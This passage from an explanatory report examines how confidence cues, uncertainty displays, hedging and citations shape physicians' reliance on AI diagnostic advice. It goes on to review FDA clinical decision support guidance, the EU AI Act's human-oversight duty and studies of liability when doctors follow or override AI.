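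Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the 2025 trial, planted errors lowered scores by 14.0 points. The cues may therefore have undone about half that drop, although the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT and possibly different cases.

The trial's abstract gives one score for all six cases, so readers can't tell from it how the cues changed responses to right advice and how they changed responses to wrong advice. This matters because half of the advice was wrong, far more than a hospital should accept from a real tool. If the cues changed scores by x points when the advice was wrong and y points when it was right, then (x + y)/2 = 7.6. The table shows what three possible values of y would mean for a tool that is right 90% of the time.

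| Effect when the advice is right | Implied effect when it is wrong | Average effect if the tool is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| +5.0 points | +10.2 points | +5.5 points |
| None | +15.2 points | +1.5 points |
| −5.0 points | +20.2 points | −2.5 points |

The cues could do harm in ordinary use if they made physicians even slightly too suspicious of good advice. A hospital should see the separate results before copying the design.

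The colours may also have worked better in the trial than they would in practice. The researchers planted the errors, so GPT-5.1 was rating a recommendation that it probably would not have made itself. A model may rate its own mistakes highly, and other models may make the same ones. Because every physician in the second group saw both cues, the trial can't show whether the colour, the baseline accuracy or the combination made the difference.

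### Other confidence displays

Telling people how accurate a tool is on average may not be enough. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that an AI had been right about 76% of the time. Their own accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw its answers. If the AI was about as accurate on these questions as it had been before, they must have rejected many correct answers. Adding explanations didn't raise accuracy further.

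A confidence figure for each case can make doctors more careful. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 28 US clinicians to classify breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. When the AI's top probability was below 90%, clinicians trusted its suggestion less, agreed with it less and took longer to decide than when they saw no probabilities.

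It is unclear whether this care improved their diagnoses. Rezaeian and colleagues conclude that high confidence led to over-reliance, based on a drop in accuracy of 1.5 percentage points. But their results table marks that drop as statistically significant, and marks a larger drop of 8.7 points, with low confidence, as far from significant. That combination is hard to explain and may be a mistake. Every clinician also saw the displays in the same order, so practice or tiredness could have affected the results.

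Doctors can accept wrong answers even when they see an uncertainty score. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts agreed with an AI's wrong classifications of blood cells in 12 of 30 responses. Some of those classifications had low uncertainty scores, which gave the experts no reason to doubt them. The experts did not classify the same cells without scores, so we can't tell from this study whether the scores helped.

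Trust is an even weaker measure of success, because higher trust and faster checking are improvements only if physicians still catch the AI's errors. *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* reports that nine physicians checking AI outlines gave higher trust ratings when they saw uncertainty information (3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2) and finished in 38.6 seconds instead of 45.2.

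More detailed uncertainty information isn't necessarily better. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), 192 people without medical jobs answered eight hard medical questions with help from a language model that was wrong on four. One group saw no uncertainty information. The other groups saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on uncertain words.

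| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Clicked a source link |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty information | 67.4% | 65.7% | 55.7% |
| Score for the whole answer | 65.7% | 61.7% | No significant change |
| Score for each step | 66.9% | 64.6% | 31.8% |
| Shading on words | 73.0% | 64.8% | No significant change |

None of the formats improved accuracy. Shading the words increased agreement with the AI, and scoring each step made people less likely to check the sources, perhaps because the scores themselves felt like a check. Doctors know more and might respond differently, but a builder shouldn't assume that a detailed display will make them more careful.

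### Hedged answers from language models

A language model can also express uncertainty in its wording, for example with "I'm not sure, but this may be an embolism". Models do this too rarely and at the wrong times. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes a study in which models' stated confidence averaged 94%, regardless of the quality of their explanations. It also describes a study in which models were less likely to explain probabilities when the situation was severe, which is when a doctor most needs those explanations.

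A model's hedging may be unrelated to whether its answer is right. *MRI-Eval* (2026) checked 5,460 answers from four models to questions about MRI physics and scanners. Hedging identified the wrong answers no better than chance.

Well-placed hedges can help people reject many of an AI's mistakes. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, showed 210 people recordings of a puzzle game in which a person told an AI which piece to place but couldn't see the result. With the AI's usual messages, people accepted 78% of its wrong moves. When the messages also described the chosen piece precisely and expressed doubt about wrong moves, people accepted 36% of the wrong moves and still accepted 74% of the correct ones.

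However, the researchers knew which moves were wrong and put the hedges there. When they placed hedges according to the model's own uncertainty, which was only slightly better than chance at identifying errors, people followed the hedges but did not make better decisions. In an earlier study that Poelitz and colleagues describe, hedging also made people less likely to accept a model's answers but did not improve their accuracy.

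A long answer can also seem more certain than it should. *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models in Vascular Surgery Cases* cites an experiment with 301 people in which trust in a model grew with the length of its answers. In the vascular surgery cases, longer answers tended to be less safe.

### When a confidence signal does more harm than good

A confidence signal helps only if it separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a tool is wrong in 20 of 100 cases, and doctors with no signal accept half of the wrong answers, making ten commission errors. Suppose also that when the tool marks its answers green for high confidence or red for low, doctors accept 80% of the wrong answers marked green and 20% of those marked red. If five of the 20 wrong answers are green, the doctors make seven errors. If 15 are green, they make 13. On these assumptions, the signal increases commission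 errors whenever more than half of the wrong answers are green.

Citations can also act as a confidence signal. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians to answer dermatology questions, then showed them answers and sources from CORA, a language model that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports. The physicians judged whether each source supported CORA's answer and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but how they responded when CORA disagreed with them depended heavily on the sources.

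| Physician's view of the sources | Adopted CORA's correct answer after a wrong one | Kept a correct answer when CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supported CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| None supported it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

In 15 of the 17 cases where physicians gave up a correct answer when CORA was wrong, they had first judged that a source supported CORA's answer. The sources may not have caused all of these errors, since a physician who already found CORA's answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously. The experiment shows that adding citations is not a sufficient safeguard, but it can't show whether citations did more good than harm overall, because nobody saw the answers without sources.

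*Just how sure are you?* suggests showing a recommendation only when the model's confidence is above a threshold, which would give doctors fewer suggestions to check. This could work for a single recommendation, but it would be a poor rule for a list. Doctors would see no list for a patient with several plausible diagnoses, even if one of them was a torn aorta that the model rated 20% likely.

### A display for the chest-pain patient

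The table shows what a display could contain before the scan and after a reassuring result. The probabilities are the ones used earlier, and the findings and track record are invented.

| | Before the scan | After the scan |
|---|---|---|
| **Next step** | Scan the chest now. Do not give a blood thinner before the result. | Start a blood thinner. |
| **Possible diagnoses** | 1. Pulmonary embolism: 70%<br>2. Aortic dissection: 20% (MUST NOT MISS)<br>3. Muscular pain: 10% | 1. Pulmonary embolism: 88%<br>2. Muscular pain: 10%<br>3. Aortic dissection: 2% (MUST NOT MISS) |
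| **For and against** | Embolism: swollen calf, breathlessness; but pain spreads to the back<br>Dissection: sudden pain that spreads to the back; but normal pulses | Embolism: swollen calf, breathlessness<br>Dissection: pain spreads to the back; but no tear on the scan |
| **Missing** | Chest scan; blood pressure in the left arm | Blood pressure in the left arm |
| **What would change the order** | A suspected tear on the scan would raise dissection to about 90%. | A difference in blood pressure between the arms would raise dissection. Stop the drug and review the scan. |
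| **Track record** | 140 of 200 similar patients rated near 70% had an embolism. | 44 of 50 similar patients rated near 88% had an embolism. |
| **On request** | Full reasoning, sources, and how the drug's benefits and harms compare | The same |

The display should immediately show the next step, the list of diagnoses and what would change their order. The rest can be in smaller type or open with a click. A real display would also need a line for the probability of all other causes, which the example leaves out for simplicity.

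The evidence for these elements varies in strength.

| Element | Evidence | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Next step | The expected values favour scanning first; alerts that asked for one action did better than those that asked for many | Indirect evidence |
| Short ranked list with percentages | Probabilities helped with seven skin diagnoses, but a list of five helped radiologists least | Mixed evidence |
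| Numbers beside the diagnoses | Wintle and colleagues' experiment with words and ranges | Good evidence, but not from clinicians |
| Must-not-miss label | People give too little weight to possibilities that nobody names, but no trial tested such a label | Mostly judgement |
| Findings for and against | Explanations helped radiologists but not primary care doctors | Mixed evidence |
| Missing data | Removing one decisive blood test lowered a system's accuracy by 54 points | Indirect evidence |
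| What would change the order | None | Judgement |
| Track record | Qazi's trial showed baseline accuracy, but together with a colour | Weak evidence |
| Details on request | Long answers can raise trust without being safer | Mostly judgement |

The wording of the next step matters as well as its content. *Development and Assessment of an Information Technology Intervention* classifies radiologists' recommendations for more imaging by whether they are complete, ambiguous or conditional, and whether they offer alternatives. For example, a complete recommendation might specify a chest X-ray in six to eight weeks to see whether a patch of pneumonia has cleared, which gives the test, the time and the purpose. Two radiologists agreed on more than 90% of these classifications, so a hospital could check a tool's recommendations in the same way. "Scan the chest now" includes the test and the time,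 and the list below it gives the reason.

Putting percentages directly beside the diagnoses follows a common pattern that *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (2025) identifies in medical software. It also avoids the problem Wintle and colleagues found with ranges that readers had to look up. Any details hidden behind a click should therefore be ones a doctor can safely skip.

Some doctors will open those details more than others. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), a study of 16 clinicians, senior clinicians checked an interactive tool's evidence more actively than junior ones. The group became more confident with the tool but not significantly more accurate, so their interest in the details doesn't prove that the details help.

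The display has no traffic light because Qazi's result needs to be repeated using a tool's real mistakes. It marks the dangerous diagnosis in words so that doctors don't have to rely on colour alone. In *Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) techniques in chest radiology imaging*, some participants said that colour blindness made the AI's images hard to read. A red label could also confuse doctors if red means "dangerous disease" in one place and "unreliable advice" in another.

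### A poor display of the same case

A worse tool could use the same probabilities and show this before the scan, on a green background:

> **Pulmonary embolism: likely. Confidence: high.** Consider anticoagulation if clinically appropriate. Other cardiac, vascular and musculoskeletal causes are possible.

Three paragraphs on the typical features of embolism follow, with five citations.

The display is dangerous even though every statement in the box is defensible. It hides aortic dissection among "vascular causes", where the doctor is likely to give it too little weight. The phrase "if clinically appropriate" leaves the doctor to work out that the drug could be fatal, and the display doesn't mention the scan. "Confidence: high" could mean that the embolism is probable, that the model has been reliable on such patients, or only that its answers were consistent. The citations may well support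 the description of an embolism without showing that this patient has one.

The display would also stay the same after the scan, because EFSA's scale defines "likely" as 66% to 90%, which covers both 70% and 88%. But the right decision would have changed from withholding the drug to giving it. If doctors followed the displayed advice before the scan in 100 such patients, about 20 people with a torn aorta would receive a blood thinner.

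## What the law says about lists and single recommendations

In the United States, the format of a tool's output can affect whether the FDA regulates the tool. From 2022, developers who wanted to stay outside the rules for medical devices had to give clinicians a list of options. Since January 2026, the FDA has also tolerated a single recommendation in some circumstances.

### The four criteria for exemption

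In December 2016, Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which removed some clinical decision support from the legal definition of a medical device. This matters to developers because a device may need FDA clearance or approval before they can sell it. As FDA guidance explains, software is exempt only if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
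2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, instead of relying mainly on the software.

The first criterion depends on the form of the data. A radiologist's written report counts as medical information, but the scan itself is an image. A tool that analyses a scan is therefore a device, even if it returns a ranked list of diagnoses rather than one. The same would apply to the skin-lesion model that gave probabilities for seven diagnoses.

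Software that makes recommendations to patients fails the third criterion, so a symptom checker for the public can't use this exemption.

### The 2022 rule

The law doesn't mention lists; the FDA introduced them in 2022, when it published its interpretation of the third criterion. Under that interpretation, software could qualify for the exemption if it offered a list of diagnoses, ranked or unranked, but not if it gave one specific diagnosis. The FDA considered that to be directing the clinician's judgement instead of supporting it, and argued that automation bias may be more likely when a clinician sees a single output than when they see several.

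The FDA also treated a risk score for a specific disease as a specific output, so a tool that reported only "pulmonary embolism: 70%" was a device. It was less clear how the agency would treat a list with a percentage beside each diagnosis, since each percentage is also a risk score for a specific disease.

Critics complained that the rule made tools offer alternatives even where clinical guidelines pointed to a single best option, according to *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026) by Covington, a law firm that advises device makers. For example, if a guideline recommended one antibiotic for a patient, the developer might have had to add others that the guideline didn't support.

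The rule was also hard to reconcile with the FDA's own examples. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Final Guidance* (2022) points out that the agency exempted warnings about drug interactions and allergies. These warnings usually give one specific message, and a doctor may see them when a decision is urgent.

### The January 2026 revision

The FDA issued revised guidance on 6 January 2026. Under this guidance, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that recommends a single option if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria. The agency reissued the document on 29 January with a minor correction, removing leftover references to time-critical decisions from the discussion of the third criterion.

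One of the FDA's examples is a tool that produces a differential diagnosis from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values. The tool may show several diagnoses, or just one when the alternatives are "highly improbable". The clinician must still review, revise and finalise the result. Suppose a patient has been tired and gaining weight for six months, and blood tests show a very high level of thyroid-stimulating hormone and a low level of thyroid hormone. The tool could presumably give an underactive thyroid as the only diagnosis.

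The FDA pairs each example with one or more similar tools that it still regulates. The table shows some of these pairs. The last column comes from an FDA webinar in March, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026).

| The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | The FDA still regulates | Criterion the regulated version fails |
|---|---|---|
| A differential diagnosis, or one diagnosis, from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values | A definitive diagnosis from images, heart tracings or other signals | First; it also directs the clinician's judgement |
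| The risk of future heart problems, from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | The same risk for the next 24 hours | Fourth |
| One care pathway for chronic low back pain | A care pathway for back pain after an injury or in another emergency | Fourth |
| One antibiotic, based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics | The same, but also analysing spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection | First |
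| A draft report with a diagnosis, based on a radiologist's findings | The same, but also analysing the image | First |

Ten versions in the full set are regulated, seven because of the data they use and three because the decision is urgent. None is regulated merely because it offers one option instead of several. For most tools, whether the software gives a list or a single recommendation now seems to matter less to the FDA than what data it analyses and how quickly the clinician must act.

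### What the revision leaves open

The FDA still reads the law to mean that software with one specific output fails the third criterion, but it has chosen not to enforce the rules against some of that software, a policy called enforcement discretion. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, from another law firm, Cooley, describes such tools as potentially "non-device", but that is not the FDA's position.

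The distinction makes little practical difference for now, but *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that the FDA can withdraw its discretion if it thinks this necessary. A company that builds a product around a single recommendation therefore has less security than one whose software meets all four criteria. The FDA also made the change without first asking for public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger consider unusual for a revision of this size.

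The agency has not defined "clinically appropriate", and Covington observes that developers have no stated method for deciding when only one option qualifies. "Highly improbable" is also vague, and it refers only to probability. If a tool gives a patient with rectal bleeding a 97% chance of haemorrhoids and a 3% chance of bowel cancer, a developer might call 3% highly improbable and show only haemorrhoids. A treatment threshold would also account for the harm of missing a cancer, and could justify keeping cancer on the list or recommending a test.

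Sometimes several plausible diagnoses call for the same treatment, so only one action is appropriate even though the diagnosis is uncertain. The FDA's general policy might cover a tool that recommends that action, but its example about improbable alternatives wouldn't help the developer decide whether the tool is covered.

Risk scores raise a similar question about time. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that the FDA regulates tools that predict events in the next 24 hours but does not say how far ahead a tool must predict to be exempt. A developer whose tool predicts heart problems over the next week therefore cannot be sure whether it is regulated.

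### Why urgent tools stay regulated

The FDA reasons that a clinician making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. Software for urgent decisions therefore fails the fourth criterion, whether it shows a list or a single answer. Before 2026, the FDA also excluded this software under the third criterion. The attorney Brad Thompson objected that this limit was not in the statute, according to BioWorld's *Thompson rips FDA guidance for CDS software*. Relying on the fourth criterion instead partly answers his objection, since reviewing the basis for a recommendation takes time.

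The FDA's examples of devices include software that uses reported electrocardiogram findings and cardiac enzyme results to identify possible heart attacks, and software that raises an alarm for sepsis or stroke. A tool that listed possible diagnoses for the man with chest pain and told the doctor to scan his chest immediately would almost certainly be a device too. The decision would be just as urgent if the tool gave only the list.

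Cooley notes that doctors make urgent decisions throughout their work, and that the FDA cites only one paper, from a 2004 aerospace conference, to support its concern about automation bias. Newer evidence, such as the timed experiment with pathology experts, is mixed.

The FDA's rule has a justification besides automation bias. Unlike a doctor with several days to choose a treatment, a doctor treating a collapsing patient often can't consult a colleague or read the guideline. It is reasonable to require more evidence about a tool when its users have fewer ways to catch its mistakes. But as Covington points out, the FDA has never defined "time-critical", so it is unclear whether the rule covers a decision that can wait a few hours.

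### What the clinician must be able to check

A list alone doesn't satisfy the fourth criterion. The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling describe the intended users and patients, the information the software needs, how the developers built it and how well it performed in clinical studies. The description should be in plain language and let a clinician judge whether the people in those studies resemble the patient.

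The output itself should show relevant facts about the patient and other "knowns/unknowns", such as missing, corrupted or unexpected data. In one FDA example, a tool suggests follow-up for patients with chronic lung disease based on their age and how far they walk each day. It shows the clinician how many days of step counts are missing and whether the counts vary widely, since either could affect the recommendation. A diagnostic tool might similarly show that a patient with suspected pancreatitis has not had a lipase test.

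The FDA classifies the software in two of its other examples as devices, even though it gives lists and the decisions aren't urgent. One program suggests follow-up options after a mammogram but doesn't adequately disclose which information it used or which factors most influenced its suggestions. The other ranks treatments for depression but doesn't give access to the full studies or identify which studies best match the patient.

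The 2026 guidance adds that developers should avoid information overload by showing the most relevant facts first and making further detail available. This fits the finding that long answers can raise trust without being safer. But it also gives developers more freedom to decide what to leave off the first screen, and they could leave off the fact that a test that would change the diagnosis is missing.

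The fourth criterion may be difficult for language models to meet. A tool that applies a published guideline can show which rule the patient met, but a language model's answer may draw on patterns from vast amounts of text. Covington notes that the guidance doesn't directly explain how AI-enabled products could meet the criteria, or how the FDA will regulate chatbots for clinicians.

### Whether the required list protected anyone

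The best argument for the 2022 rule is that it sent single-answer tools to the FDA for review, where developers might have had to show that their tools were safe and effective. Gonzalez and Newberger worry that the 2026 revision puts innovation ahead of safety, because risk scores and likely diagnoses can endanger patients if nobody has properly validated them. A list could also remind a doctor of a disease that a single answer would have left out.

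But the rule didn't require the extra options to be useful. A developer could avoid review by adding weak alternatives below the answer the tool would have given without them. Patients then lost the protection of a review for a list that helped them little. In the radiology experiment with GPT-4, doctors who saw five diagnoses followed a wrong first suggestion more often than those who saw one.

A simple calculation shows when added options help. Suppose the first recommendation is wrong for a share w of patients. The alternatives let doctors correct a share e of those errors, but lead them to abandon a correct recommendation in a share d of the other cases. The list reduces errors only if

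w·e > (1 − w)d

If the first recommendation is wrong for 30% of patients and a list helps doctors correct a fifth of these errors, the list does more good than harm as long as doctors abandon fewer than about 8.6% of correct recommendations. If the first recommendation is wrong for only 5% of patients, the limit falls to about 1.1% at the same correction rate. These figures are illustrative, but they support the FDA's decision to allow a single output when the answer is clear. They also show why it is dangerous to apply this exception to cases that only look clear.

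No trial has compared patients' outcomes under the two versions of the guidance. Judging from experiments, the list itself probably protected few people. Reviewing single-answer tools may have protected more, depending on how many developers went through review instead of adding options to avoid it.

### The FDA's plans for generative AI

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, the technology behind language models. The FDA says the paper is not guidance and changes no policy. It asks for views on a way of assessing risk based on what the software does and how much harm a wrong output could cause.

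*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes a scale with four levels. At the lowest level, the software gives information without directing anyone. At the second it directs an action, at the third it takes an action under a professional's supervision, and at the fourth it acts with full autonomy. The scale does not include the number of options the software presents.

The FDA suggests that an output can become more directive as it gets more specific, personalised or action-oriented. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), an output can be directive even if the software avoids words such as "recommend" and "consider", and adding a disclaimer may not change that. Under this approach, "consider anticoagulation if clinically appropriate" could still count as directing a doctor to give a blood thinner. A list that ends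 with one clear instruction could be as directive as a single recommendation.

The agency also asks whether the risk is different when the tool's user is a generalist rather than a specialist. The question is sensible because the primary care doctors and radiologists in the experiments responded differently to explanations.

The FDA's discussion paper does not settle which generative AI functions are devices. Covington warned in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that formal policy could be months or years away. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that in October the FDA put draft guidance on generative AI among its top priorities for the next 12 months. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported in *GenAI* in November that the discussion paper drew more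 than 500 comments with competing advice.

### The European Union's oversight duty

The European Union's AI Act addresses automation bias but doesn't require a system to list possible diagnoses. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, and disregard or override it.

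Awareness alone may not protect patients, since the physicians in Pakistan who took a 20-hour course on AI still adopted many planted errors. A developer would have a better case for compliance if tests showed that clinicians using the tool's actual display could catch its mistakes.

This duty does not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to either 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

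### Liability when a doctor departs from AI advice

A doctor who overrides an AI may also worry about being sued if the patient is harmed. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested how potential jurors might react. They gave each of 2,000 US adults one of four stories in which an AI recommended standard or unusual treatment, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed.

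When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged doctors less harshly for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended unusual care, doctors who rejected the advice and gave standard care did not get similar protection. Doctors therefore have some reason to think that agreeing with an AI is legally safer, at least when it recommends standard care.

In a later experiment, *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), mock jurors judged radiologists who had missed an abnormality. They were more likely to side with the patient if an AI had detected the abnormality than if the radiologist had used no AI. Telling them how often the AI was wrong weakened this effect. Both experiments measured the opinions of people who had read short case descriptions, not verdicts after a trial with expert witnesses.

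Neither experiment tested a list. A list could make a doctor's position harder to defend, because a patient's lawyer could point to a correct diagnosis in eighth place that the doctor never investigated. The same list could also help the doctor by showing that the tool rated that diagnosis unlikely. A record of why the doctor ruled out the diagnosis would probably matter more than its place on the list.
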